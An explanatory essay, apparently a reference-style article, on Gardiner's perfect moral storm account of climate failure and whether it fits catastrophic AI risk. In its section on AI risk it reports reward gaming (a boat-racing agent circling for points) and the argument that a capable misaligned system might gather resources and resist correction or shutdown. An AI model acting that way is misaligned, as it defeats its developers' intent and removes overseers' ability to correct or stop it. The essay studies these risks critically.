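# The perfect moral storm: Stephen Gardiner's account of climate failure applied to AI risk

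## Gardiner's account of climate change as a perfect moral storm

The perfect moral storm is an account of why humanity might fail to avert a danger that almost nobody wants. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed it for climate change in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006). He argues that climate change combines several separate difficulties that threaten people's ability to act ethically, and that the combination makes it easy for people not to notice that they are acting badly. Some writers now see a similar pattern in the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they are right depends on details of the climate case that the storm metaphor leaves out.

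Gardiner wants to explain why climate diplomacy has failed. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, the world's governments agreed to a UN convention to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Gardiner (2026), in *We Never Had Paris*, recounts what followed: a voluntary phase that soon failed, binding targets for developed countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the United States' withdrawal from Kyoto in 2001, a widely condemned meeting in Copenhagen in 2009, and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Yet Gardiner (2024), in *Why Climate Action Demands Democracy*, reports that annual global emissions were higher than ever. He thinks the structure of the problem is a deeper cause of the failure than the fossil fuel interests and hostile politicians that many people blame.

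### The shipwreck and the thesis

The metaphor comes from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing vessel that met three bad storms at once. For Gardiner, a perfect storm is an unusual convergence of independently harmful factors that is likely to end very badly, perhaps catastrophically. Because the factors are independent, solving one leaves the others in place. In a perfect *moral* storm, the factors threaten "our ability to behave ethically".

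The 2006 paper is about the process of making climate policy. It leaves aside what a fair policy would contain, such as where to cap global emissions and how to share them out. Gardiner's thesis is that even if philosophers settled those questions, people might still find it difficult to act.

He builds the first two storms out of three characteristics of the climate problem:

- **Dispersion of causes and effects.** A town that burns coal breathes its own soot, but its carbon dioxide alters the climate everywhere.
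- **Fragmentation of agency.** A vast number of individuals and institutions cause climate change, and no comprehensive structure unites them into something that could decide to stop.
- **Institutional inadequacy.** The institutions that exist are largely national, and they lack the means to make a worldwide rule stick.

Each characteristic can be understood both spatially and temporally. Gardiner calls the spatial version the global storm. Emissions from one country harm people in others, the agents are states, and no world government or effective lesser system coordinates them. Most discussion of climate politics is about this version of the problem.

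### The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons

Writers on climate usually sharpen the global storm with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Gardiner states it for a group of agents who are each deciding whether to pollute, in two conditions:

- **PD1.** It is collectively rational to cooperate. Each agent prefers the outcome in which everyone restricts pollution to the outcome in which no one does.
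- **PD2.** It is individually rational to pollute. Any agent who is free to choose prefers polluting to holding back, whatever the others do.

With two countries, the payoffs might look like this. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | B restricts | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
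| **A pollutes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restricts, A gets 4 by polluting and 3 by restricting. If B pollutes, A gets 2 by polluting and 1 by restricting. A therefore does better by polluting in either case, and the same holds for B, which is PD2. So both pollute and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restricted, which is PD1. Gardiner calls the situation paradoxical because neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

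A tragedy of the commons, a term from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, is essentially a prisoner's dilemma over a shared resource, which in the climate case is the atmosphere. No country wants serious climate change, so PD1 appears to hold. Each country would also like the others to cut emissions while it carries on as before, so PD2 appears to hold too.

This diagnosis leaves room for hope, because people often resolve commons problems, particularly when they also deal with one another on other matters, as states do on trade and security. The usual remedy is enforceable sanctions, or in Hardin's words "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Suppose a treaty fines any polluter 2 points. In the table, A now gets 2 from polluting if B restricts and 0 if B pollutes, compared with 3 and 1 from restricting, so restricting is better for A whatever B does. National governments can punish their own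 polluters, but no comparable authority can enforce a fine on the governments themselves. Still, on this analysis, each government has a reason to help create one.

### What makes the global storm worse

Gardiner then describes three features of climate change that make such an agreement harder to reach. One is scientific uncertainty, especially about effects on particular countries. A government that does not know how much it would lose from unchecked warming cannot fill in the bottom right cell of the table. It may suspect that it would do better with climate change than without it, and if that is right, PD1 is false for that country. Or it may expect to suffer less than its rivals and hold out for a smaller share of the costs.

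The causes of climate change are also deeply embedded in existing economies. Most emissions come from burning fossil fuels, which supply the energy that supports the way people live. Those who profit from the current system will resist change, and many of them have political and economic power. Large changes to ordinary life also raise awkward questions about "who we are and what we want to be". The sacrifices involved in acting are concrete, while the harms of not acting seem vague. Gardiner thinks this feeds a bias towards the status quo, so that people treat uncertainty as a reason to delay, when in other cases it might make them more cautious.

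The symmetrical table leaves out what Gardiner calls skewed vulnerabilities. Richer nations bear most of the responsibility for past emissions, while poorer nations face the worst effects and are badly placed to hold anyone to account. Gardiner's example in the 2026 paper is Bangladesh, which is extremely vulnerable to coastal flooding but emits so little per person that it would already comply with a global cut of 50 to 80 per cent. Many small island states emit even less and may not survive the rising water. Rich countries have a further motive for holding back, because acting on climate justice means admitting that global norms of responsibility exist, and others may then raise poverty and human rights as well.

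### The stag hunt, and an assumption behind both games

The stag hunt is a game that fits some failures of cooperation better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Each hunter decides independently whether to go after a stag or a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag is worth more and takes cooperation to catch.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
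| **A hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each hunter does best to hunt whatever the other hunts, so hunting stag together and both hunting hare are both stable outcomes. Both hunters prefer the stag, but doubt about each other can prevent them from hunting it. With these numbers, A should hunt stag only if the chance that B will do so is greater than one half. Good enough assurance would therefore secure cooperation without a fine. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance alone would not be enough, because a country that felt certain of the others' restraint would still gain by polluting.

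In 2011 Gardiner expanded the paper into a book of the same name. Two of its commentators, Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler, argued that he had neglected the stag hunt. They suggested that countries are stuck hunting hare on climate because, although all would prefer strong joint action, they cannot easily get there. In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2013) was unconvinced and gave two replies, depending on whose interests a government serves. If it serves only people alive today, a weak treaty may already be its stag, because the treaty requires little of them and the worst harm comes later. If it also serves future citizens, the present course exposes them to catastrophe, and it is hard to see why the government would accept that as a tolerable hare. It might want strong action whatever other countries did. Neither reply counts against using the stag hunt to model parties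 who expect to suffer the harm themselves.

A similar doubt applies to the prisoner's dilemma, which is not Gardiner's own model of climate change. He warns in an endnote to the 2006 paper that it needs background assumptions which its users seldom defend. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, he points out that the usual version assumes that each government reliably represents its citizens "in perpetuity", and he doubts that this idea passes even a "laugh test". His essay *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014) calls the standard analysis a dangerous mistake because it hides what present people are doing to future generations.

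In the 2026 paper, Gardiner goes further and argues that if governments did protect their citizens indefinitely, the short-term gains from defecting would stop mattering to them, and PD2 would fail. That seems too quick, because a small country that cared about its distant descendants could still gain by leaving the cuts to others. Its own emissions barely change the climate those descendants will inherit. But Gardiner's main objection still holds. PD1 requires each country to want the strong collective outcome, and a government that looks only a few years ahead may not want it.

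### The other two storms, and moral corruption

That possibility leads to the intergenerational storm, in which the same three characteristics apply across time. Gardiner cites figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 15 to 40 per cent of any carbon dioxide emitted will remain in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years. Burning fuel brings benefits now, mainly cheap energy, but much of the harm falls on later people, who cannot bargain with those who cause it. Each generation in turn is tempted to take the benefits and pass on the harm. Gardiner calls the resulting pattern the tyranny of the contemporary and isolates it in an idealised model, the pure intergenerational problem, in which generations do not overlap. He considers this storm more serious than the global one. When Pedruelo (2015), in *Short-term Goodies versus Long-term Harm*, asked him why governments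 had managed to protect the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, his main answer was that the ozone problem, though it also crossed borders, had nowhere near the same intergenerational reach.

The theoretical storm is the weakness of the ideas people might use to solve the problem. Gardiner writes that even the best theories struggle with scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, people whose existence depends on choices made now, and the standing of animals and nature. Climate change involves all of these at once. The 2006 paper asserts this more than it argues for it, in a single short section. The 2011 book develops the subject further, with one chapter on how political institutions and theories handle a global threat and another on cost-benefit analysis.

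The storms together encourage what Gardiner calls moral corruption, in which people think and talk about a problem in distorted ways that suit those who would otherwise have to act. A complicated problem always has some real difficulty that people can focus on, through selective attention or unreasonable doubt, to put off acting without feeling selfish. Gardiner applies this suspicion to his own field, suggesting that the global storm may get so much attention partly because living people are more comfortable discussing a conflict between states than a charge that they are exploiting future generations. In his 2013 reply, he clarifies that his main subject is public discourse, and that people who offer a distorting argument need not be corrupt themselves.

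### Later additions to the framework

The framework has grown since 2006. In the original paper, animals and nature appeared only as one of the subjects that theory handles badly. The 2026 paper describes a problem that is global, intergenerational and "crosses species boundaries", in a setting where both theories and institutions are weak. Nature became a separate storm before 2026, though, since a review of the 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews already mentions an "ecological storm" and criticizes Gardiner's treatment of it as inadequate. His 2024 essay describes a tyranny of humanity over the nonhuman, and the parallel he has in mind is that one party holds the power while the other has no way to answer back.

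Gardiner has never confined the account to climate. The introduction to the 2011 book has a section on "The Wider Relevance of the Model". In his interview with Pedruelo, he called climate change "only the first of this general kind" of global, intergenerational and ecological problem. The 2026 paper also finds the tyranny of the contemporary, usually in some impure form, in nuclear proliferation, nuclear waste and intensive agriculture, but its list does not include AI.

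### What "AI risk" means

People use "AI risk" for harms ranging from an unfair hiring decision to human extinction. A comparison with Gardiner's climate case concerns harms that would be catastrophic for whole societies or for humanity. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the main philosophical arguments that AI could do harm on this scale. They focus on dangers that arise from the systems themselves and set aside deliberate misuse, which could also lead to disaster.

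The central term is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend. It can arise without malice, from the way developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a task by trial and error. A reward signal scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the system to score better next time. The reward may poorly reflect what the developer wanted. Bales and colleagues describe a case in which developers rewarded a system for collecting points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles picking up points without ever winning the race. Even a well-chosen reward can leave a system with habits that fail in new surroundings. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them after researchers moved it to a place without monsters.

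The worry about loss of human control concerns systems with the same defect as the harmless circling boat but far greater capabilities. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal, including an unintended one. A capable system might therefore gather resources and resist correction or shutdown as a means to its goal, until people could no longer stop it. Critics dispute several steps in this argument. Some doubt that advanced systems must have goals of the relevant kind, and others think the goals developers instil will be less arbitrary than the argument assumes. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the argument as aiming for plausibility rather than proof.

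They also ask why anyone would release a system that posed such a danger, which is close to the question Gardiner asks about emissions. They answer that some people might not take the danger seriously, "just as some are unconcerned by ...". Companies and governments might also compete, and a race leaves less time for safety. Or a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only in use, so its makers would discover the risk too late. The climate reference is brief and concerns public attitudes. Of the three answers, competition is closest to Gardiner's global storm.

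Catastrophe could also arrive at different speeds. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and distinguishes two paths to it. Decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. Accumulative risk builds through many smaller harms over a long period. A society might survive misinformation, lost privacy, and economic or political disruption separately, but together they weaken its resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Accumulative risk does not require a superintelligent machine.

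Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. The two are alike in how the harm grows, but they may differ in who suffers it. AI harms that build up over twenty years could fall mostly on the people who caused them, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from a power station will outlast everyone who used its electricity.

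## Why conflict between generations is the hardest part of the account

Gardiner thinks the intergenerational storm is harder to escape than the global one because the parties do not all exist at the same time. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can threaten one another, bargain, and set up an authority to enforce what they agree. Present people can do none of this with people who will live three hundred years from now. Gardiner isolates this difficulty in the pure intergenerational problem, a model in which generations do not overlap.

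### The pure intergenerational problem

In the 2006 paper, Gardiner defines the model by two conditions, which he words to match PD1 and PD2:

- **PIP1.** Cooperation is collectively rational for most generations. Almost all of them would rather see every generation restrict its pollution than see every generation overpollute.
- **PIP2.** It is individually rational for every generation not to cooperate. Any generation with the power to decide prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

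The words "most" and "almost" in PIP1 leave room for one exception, the first generation. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four generations gains 1 by polluting, and that its pollution costs every later generation 3. If all four hold back, each gets 0.

| Generation | Gain from polluting | Loss from earlier pollution | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G1** | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **G2** | +1 | −3 | −2 |
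| **G3** | +1 | −6 | −5 |
| **G4** | +1 | −9 | −8 |

G2, G3 and G4 would all prefer that everyone hold back, which would give each of them 0. G1 would not, because it has no predecessors to suffer from and would give up 1 for nothing. This pattern is PIP1. G2's choice illustrates PIP2. G2 gets −2 by polluting and −3 by holding back if G1 has polluted, or 1 and 0 respectively if G1 has held back. Polluting is better for G2 by 1 in either case, and the same is true of every other generation. Yet when G1 pollutes to gain 1, its successors lose a total of 9.

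G1's refusal also affects the choices of later generations, which Gardiner calls a domino effect. Once G1 has polluted, G2 has lost its 3 points whatever it does. G2 now faces the same choice G1 did, since it would lose 1 point by restraining itself and only others would benefit, and G3 then inherits the same position. The effect matters most for a generation that does not quite fit PIP2, because it would willingly do its share in a scheme that everyone joined. By the time its turn came, the scheme would already have failed.

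In the earlier example of two countries, a fine of 2 points was enough to make restraint worthwhile. The same fine would work on G1, but nobody alive in G1's time has a reason to impose it. Reciprocity also fails because G2 doesn't exist yet. G2 would gladly give G1 2 points to hold back, since it would save 3, and G1 would accept, since it would give up only 1, but G2 cannot make the transfer. It also cannot withhold trade or military help, as one state can from another. Gardiner writes that the obstacle to enforcement between states is "largely practical" and that new institutions can remove it, but the obstacle seems to be built in when generations never coexist. People alive now may therefore settle for a weak climate agreement that suits their own interests, a criticism he later makes of the Paris Agreement.

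### The tyranny of the contemporary

Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, describes the same pattern without the two conditions. Groups G1, G2, G3 and so on live in separate periods. Each cares only about what happens in its own period, and each can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Every group can engage in front-loaded activities, which benefit it and burden later groups. These can be omissions as well as actions. In the cases that concern Gardiner most, the benefits are modest and the burdens severe. The burdens also accumulate, so G2 bears only what G1 passes on, while G4 bears what G1, G2 and G3 have all passed on.

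This version assumes less than the 2006 one. PIP1 and PIP2 are claims about rational choice, so a critic might reject them along with the theory of rationality behind them. The 2022 version rests only on the prediction that a group with a motive to do something and no motive against it will do it. The motive need not be selfish. Members of G1 might be very generous to one another and use the proceeds of cheap coal to feed their own poor. If their generosity does not extend beyond their own period, G2 still suffers the harm from burning the coal.

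A generation can also pass the buck by failing to invest. In his chapter of the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, Gardiner contrasts front-loaded goods with back-loaded goods, whose costs come first and whose benefits go to later people. He expects each generation to produce too many front-loaded goods and too few back-loaded ones. Cutting emissions means giving up a front-loaded good, and preparing for the effects of warming means supplying a back-loaded one, so under this model people will do too little of both.

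The chapter's other main example is nuclear power. The present generation gets most of the electricity, while many later generations have to look after the waste. Under an International Atomic Energy Agency principle, the predicted effects of waste on future people's health should not exceed the levels acceptable today. Gardiner objects that people today accept the risk in return for a benefit, while future people may get only the risk. He compares the principle to the reasoning of a man away on business who hears that his office is on fire. The man begs a colleague to run in and save his signed photograph of David Beckham, on the grounds that he would take the risk himself.

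Gardiner calls the tyranny of the contemporary a "basic standing threat", comparable to the threat a majority poses to minorities in a democracy. He thinks institutions should guard against it permanently, even when no crisis is under way, and he would reject any ethical theory that permitted a clear case of it. In the 2026 paper, Gardiner adds that the pattern can appear over various timescales, and within governments, corporations and families as well as between whole generations. Extending the idea this far weakens it, because the smaller cases often lack the feature that makes the model so bleak, which is that G2 can do nothing to G1. Shareholders, for example, can sue a board that leaves its successors a ruined factory.

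### Why climate change fits the model

How well a real problem fits the model depends largely on when the harm arrives. Gardiner describes climate change as resilient, backloaded and deferred. It is resilient because people cannot easily remove large quantities of carbon dioxide from the air, so a society that wants lower concentrations has to plan well ahead. It is backloaded because the climate change people experience at any time comes mainly from earlier emissions. It is deferred because today's emissions will have their full effects only later.

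Resilience makes delay more harmful. Backloading hides the connection between cause and effect, so by the time people notice the harm, they are already committed to worse harm. Deferral puts the problem too far in the future to concern politicians who think about the next election or the rest of their careers. It also weakens the will to act, because the people who would have to make the sacrifices would not benefit most from them.

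The 2026 paper gives newer figures, particularly for sea level, which Gardiner uses as an example of a process with a "long fuse". The oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly that the sea will keep rising for centuries to millennia. According to the projections he cites from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the rise by 2150 would be around 1 metre across a range of scenarios. Over 2,000 years it would be 2 to 3 metres if warming stopped at 1.5°C, and 19 to 22 metres at 5°C. A rise of about 2 metres would swamp cities such as New York and Shanghai. Abrupt changes could cause some harms sooner. Gardiner treats that possibility separately, but he does not think it removes the basic problem.

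### How delay makes the problem worse

In the four-generation example, every generation does the same amount of damage. Gardiner argues that the real case is worse in three ways, which he calls multiplier effects.

The problem also grows over time. Inaction leaves later people with more warming to cope with, and it allows further investment in power stations and other equipment that runs on fossil fuel, which makes changing course more expensive. When Gardiner wrote, emissions were also rising by about 2 per cent a year, which adds 22 per cent in ten years and 35 per cent in fifteen. In the example, if G1's pollution does 3 units of harm to each later generation, G2's does 4 and G3's does 5, the net results for G1 to G4 become +1, −2, −6 and −11.

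Delay may also create new victims. Suppose that climate change already threatens generations A, B and C, but that prompt action by A would protect all later generations. If A does nothing, the harm reaches D and E as well. A has then harmed people who would otherwise have been safe, which many moral views treat as a graver wrong than failing to help people who were already in trouble.

The last multiplier is the tragic choice. A's delay might push the climate past a threshold in D's lifetime, making conditions so bad that D can protect itself only by emitting still more, at F's expense. If self-defence can sometimes justify harming innocent people, D may be acting permissibly. F may then have to do the same to H. Gardiner blames A for putting its successors in a position where even decent people pass on harm. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, he calls this escalation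 and warns of a downward spiral in both living conditions and ethics. The argument depends on the disputed premise that self-defence can justify harming people who pose no threat.

### Can generations act as one?

Fragmentation of agency is harder to overcome across time than across space. Separate states could in principle form a union with one legislature and one police force, and so become a single agent. The generations of a country cannot do this, because they can never all meet. Gardiner concludes that agents scattered in time, unlike those scattered in space, can at best "act as if they were a single agent".

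Gardiner makes the point briefly and does not rest his case on it. It is open to question, because states, churches and universities do seem to act over centuries, and a government may repay money borrowed before any of its current ministers were born. But each generation in such an institution has to decide again whether to honour the arrangement. The founders can no longer enforce it, and those who will bear the consequences of a breach have no say. This practical problem remains even if a lasting institution is a real agent. Gardiner puts more weight on the combination of fragmentation across time and deferred harm, which gives each generation both the freedom to break the arrangement and something to gain from doing so.

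### Overlap between generations

Real generations overlap, and some philosophers think this is enough to refute the model. One of them is David Gauthier, a contractarian who bases justice on cooperation that benefits everyone involved. He observes that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body" (quoted in Arrhenius 1999, *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*). Everyone cooperates with people both older and younger, who cooperate with others in turn, so people are linked indirectly throughout history. For instance, the old depend on the young for care and taxes, and the young will one day depend on people younger still. The philosopher Joseph Heath points out that the result in which a generation invests nothing for its successors arises only in models without overlap.

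Gardiner replies in a note to the 2006 paper that overlap between generations complicates the basic problem but does not resolve it. In *A Contract on Future Generations?*, he argues that contract theories face fundamental difficulties between generations, and says that Gauthier and John Rawls postulate a chain of connection to overcome them. The *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice* chapter suggests that the issue could be avoided by defining the current generation as everyone now alive and everyone they will live to meet. Generations in this sense do not overlap, but each is very long, so much of the conflict between old and young no longer counts as conflict between generations.

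A better defence is that the harm may be delayed. Suppose that G2 overlaps with G1 and has some power over it. In the original example, G2 loses 3 from G1's pollution, so it has good reason to use that power. But if the pollution harms G3 and G4 and not G2, then G2 has no reason of its own to object, and may even share in the benefits. Cooperation between overlapping generations can protect the distant future only if each generation in the chain has a stake in restraining the one before it. When the delay is long enough, the generations nearest the polluter may have none.

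Generations alive at the same time may also have different interests. Thiery and colleagues (2021), whom Gardiner cites, estimated people's lifetime exposure to extreme events. Changes in how often these events occur make relatively little difference to people who were over 55 in 2020, but children who were under 10 that year face roughly a fourfold increase in exposure even if warming stops at 1.5°C. Older people, who usually dominate decision-making, could therefore pass burdens to people they already know, most of whom are too young to stop them.

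The wider dispute about reciprocity remains open. *Justice Across Generations* (Gentile 2026) distinguishes several conceptions of reciprocity, which apply differently to overlapping and non-overlapping generations. The overlap objection to Gardiner's account is strongest where harm arrives within a few decades and weakens as the delay grows.

### Care for one's children

The model also assumes that each generation is indifferent to what happens after it, which is plainly false of most parents. With the numbers in the example, a little concern would change the result. If G1 values a point lost by G2 at more than a third of a point of its own, it will hold back, even if it cares nothing for G3 and G4. If it cares equally about all three successors, any value above a ninth is enough. So if people do care about their descendants, the model needs another explanation of why they keep polluting.

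Part of the explanation is that parental care is narrow. Parents can help their own children more by leaving them money than by cutting emissions, which benefits the whole world, and affection for children and grandchildren does not extend to people many centuries ahead. Gardiner instead points to institutions. He distinguishes three possible causes of the tyranny of the contemporary. Under *ruthlessness*, people care only about their own interests, narrowly understood. Under *shallowness*, they misunderstand those interests, perhaps because advertising has led them to value consumption too highly. Under *obliviousness*, people may care about the future, but institutions such as markets and governments with short election cycles do not reflect that concern, so policy looks as though nobody cared.

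Gardiner thinks all three contribute to climate change and that obliviousness matters most. He is optimistic that people have enough concern for the future, or could be roused to it, but he concedes that this is an empirical question. He is wary of relying on "win-win" policies, such as promoting renewable energy because it is cheap. Such policies may well work, but only where the interests of present and future people happen to coincide, in which case there is no true tyranny of the contemporary to overcome. Where those interests diverge, only concern for future people will help.

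For climate change, this answer shifts the model from describing generations that do not care about future generations to largely describing institutions that act as if nobody cared. This makes it a more believable description of real societies, and a more hopeful one, since institutions are easier to replace than human nature.

### A global constitutional convention

To address this problem, Gardiner proposed a worldwide body to design institutions that would protect future people in *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations*. His model is the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which produced the United States Constitution. The global convention would be temporary and would recommend rules for creating and limiting public authority over matters that affect the distant future. Gardiner denies that he is calling for world government, because the convention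 would itself decide how much power to centralise and which existing institutions to keep as a check.

He has suggested a set of guidelines, six of which appear in the 2022 essay by Gardiner:

- Comprehensiveness: the convention should consider a very broad range of global and intergenerational issues, of which climate change is only one.
- Standing authority: it should aim mainly at permanent institutions.
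- Generational representation: people expected to live in different periods should have separate representatives.
- Indefinite time horizon: representation should extend for centuries at least, and probably millennia.
- Mutual accountability: the convention and other major institutions should answer to one another.
- Functional adequacy: its design should make it highly likely to produce recommendations that are equal to the task.

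Most other reformers want something smaller, such as a parliamentary ombudsman for the future, youth quotas or a world climate bank. Gardiner thinks these would leave most of the threat in place. He also argues that ambitious versions of them would reproduce his own proposal. For example, if every country added a legislative chamber for future generations, the chambers would still have to coordinate on global threats, and their delegates would meet in something very like a convention. He dismisses a UN envoy for future generations as "woefully inadequate", except perhaps as an interim measure.

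Gardiner answers the objection that governments would never agree by noting that the Philadelphia convention took only a few months, that UN climate talks have also been slow, and that people once thought the fall of the Berlin Wall politically impossible. But the Philadelphia precedent helps him less than he suggests. The delegates of 1787 were uniting states whose living citizens could expect to benefit from the union. They solved a problem among people living at the same time in different places, which by his own account is the easier kind. A convention for the future would ask living people to accept limits for the sake of later generations, and living people would have to speak for those generations. It could succeed only if obliviousness is the main cause of the problem, since a ruthless generation would have no reason to call a convention.

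### Karnein's threshold and the squandering generation

The philosopher Anja Karnein agrees that future people need some protection but thinks Gardiner's proposal goes too far. Gardiner quotes and answers several of her objections. She worries that institutions with an open-ended mandate will lose focus or give too much weight to what present people suppose future people want. She also thinks bodies with specific goals would be more promising, because it is fairly clear which policies threaten permanent devastation. Gardiner doubts that dangers are so easy to spot. He says that scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck, and that serious investigation of climate change took a long time even after people had raised the possibility.

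Karnein instead proposes a high threshold of harm. Future generations will be able to govern themselves, so they need special protection only against policies with irreversible and extremely bad effects. A policy crosses the threshold when it would force later people to "permanently exert most of their creative energies" on avoiding disasters that their predecessors caused. Gardiner has some sympathy with this, having written that climate policy would fall short if people could enjoy human rights only by devoting nearly all their time and resources to defending themselves against the climate. But he finds the threshold too permissive. It seems to allow a generation to inflict a meagre existence on its successors, as in a strict lockdown, provided they still have time to write or paint. Because it requires the burden to be permanent, it also seems to allow hardships that come and go.

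Gardiner's main counterexample is the squandering generation. It inherits a thriving society with good infrastructure and a healthy environment, and could maintain all this with very little sacrifice, but it prefers to use up its inheritance on consumption and leisure. It does so because it cannot be bothered to maintain what it has, not because of an emergency or an ideal of a simpler life. It consults Karnein's threshold and stops just short of crossing it. Its successors will be much poorer, with a dirtier environment and fewer opportunities, but with effort they can scrape by and still pursue a few projects of their own.

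Gardiner calls this behaviour "ethically outrageous". He offers no theory of why it is outrageous, and relies on most readers sharing his judgement. He suggests that the size of the harm is not all that matters, because the squanderers also betray a relationship with those who built the society and those who will inherit it.

Karnein could accept this verdict and still keep her threshold, which concerns when future people need special institutions. A generation may do many wrongs that do not require a global authority to prevent them. Gardiner must also show that ordinary politics cannot restrain the squanderers. His model gives him an argument for this, since their successors have no vote until the inheritance is gone. But the same fact supports Karnein's case against a broad mandate, because future people would be equally unable to correct officials who misjudged what they wanted.

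## The view that advanced AI is another perfect moral storm

Gardiner thinks that AI may be another perfect moral storm. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, a reply to commentators on his 2026 paper, he recalls that he has elsewhere listed artificial intelligence as a plausible example, along with financial deregulation and ocean acidification. He gives no argument for any item on the list. Nobody seems to have applied his account to AI storm by storm, even in 2025 and 2026. The best case for applying it therefore has to draw on several writers, some of whom had other purposes.

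The same reply makes it easier for AI to qualify as a perfect moral storm. Two commentators, Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, objected that the storm metaphor suggests freak bad luck, when global diplomacy fails all the time. Gardiner answers that he has mostly stopped calling perfect storms "unusual", the word he used in 2006, and that he expects such problems to become a central part of human experience over the next few centuries. He adds that some real cases involve only some of the storms, while others involve all of them in a weak form. He calls a case "degenerate" if it shows the basic dynamics in an impure but recognisable way.

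AI could therefore differ from climate change in several respects and still count as a perfect moral storm. But a standard this loose would also include many other international problems, so it matters which features AI shares with climate change and how closely.

### Who has compared the two

*The perfect technological storm* (Kaas 2024) comes closest to Gardiner's wording but is about a different danger. Kaas describes a convergence of factors that "threaten our ability to behave ethically", a phrase Gardiner also uses. The factors are that AI systems are opaque, that people trust machines too much, and that it is hard to say who is responsible for what a machine does. Together they encourage what Kaas calls moral complacency, in which people give up responsibility for decisions that involve AI. The argument relies on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning,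 the calculation at which machines excel, and judgment, which requires ethical commitments that machines lack.

When software rejects a loan application, a bank official may be unable to see why, assume that the software is right, and expect its maker to answer for any mistake. This can happen in one office in one afternoon, so Kaas's storm does not need to be global or intergenerational. It is most like Gardiner's moral corruption, except that complacent people may no longer see a decision as theirs, instead of making excuses for it as corrupted people do.

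*Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) is much closer to Gardiner's subject. Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, compares the world's response to climate change with its response to the possible loss of human control over AI. He says the climate response includes forty years of scientific panels, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars in spending and compulsory financial disclosures. The AI response, by his account, consists of a few underfunded safety institutes, some voluntary commitments and a small community of researchers. He calls this difference a moral choice that people are making by inaction, and "the path of least resistance".

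That charge resembles Gardiner's, but the two writers disagree about climate policy. Chatonsky thinks it is inadequate but still treats it as the model for AI policy, and he wants an AI counterpart of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Gardiner thinks the Paris Agreement mainly gives an appearance of progress, and if he is right, AI policy could catch up with climate policy and still fail.

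In their introduction to a 2022 issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review on existential and unknown risks, Jörg Tremmel and his co-editors compare climate change to a ship heading for a cliff in fog, whose crew know what a crash would be like but not where the cliff is. They compare AI to the Bermuda Triangle, where a crew know that ships have vanished but not why. The editors treat both as risks to future generations, but they do not ask whether AI lets one generation benefit at the expense of the next.

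In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, Baum and Owe (2023) raise concerns that fit the tyranny of humanity over the nonhuman that Gardiner added to his account, though they do not use his framework. Their main complaint is that work on AI ethics is overwhelmingly about humans. For example, researchers have studied how AI systems reproduce prejudices against groups of people, but Baum and Owe knew of no work on bias against animals or nature. They also doubt that aligning AI with human values is enough, and they ask what people might owe to sentient machines or artificial life, if such things are possible.

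Baum and Owe also compare advanced AI to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, because either could do extreme good or extreme harm. This may be a better comparison than emissions, because AI developers want the capabilities that create the danger, whereas carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product that a power company would gladly avoid.

### The features compared

The table grades how well each feature of the climate case carries over to catastrophic AI risk.

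| Feature | Match | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Dispersed effects** | Strong | A catastrophe that began with a system in one country could reach every other country. |
| **Fragmented agency** | Partial | Many people and organisations use AI, but few build the most capable models. |
| **Weak institutions** | Strong | No world authority can enforce a safety rule. |
| **Vested interests** | Strong | Many of those best placed to slow development profit from continuing it. |
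| **Uncertainty** | Strong | Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen. |
| **Skewed vulnerability** | Partial | Most countries have no control over frontier models, but the countries that build them are in danger too. |
| **Effects on nonhumans** | Partial | Serious effects are plausible, but few people have studied them. |
| **Costs to people not yet born** | Doubtful | The loss could be immense, but the harm might come first to people now alive. |

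Agency is fragmented enough to cause familiar problems of cooperation. In the *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), Robert de Neufville summarises a review he wrote with Seth Baum and describes safe AI as a matter of collective action because the outcome depends on many actors. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) explains why some of them may break agreements they support. Following an ethical standard takes time and money, and ignoring it may bring rewards such as a lucrative contract for autonomous weapons. The paper cites a survey that found at least 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them published since 2016. As with climate change, people have found it much easier to state shared aims than to enforce them.

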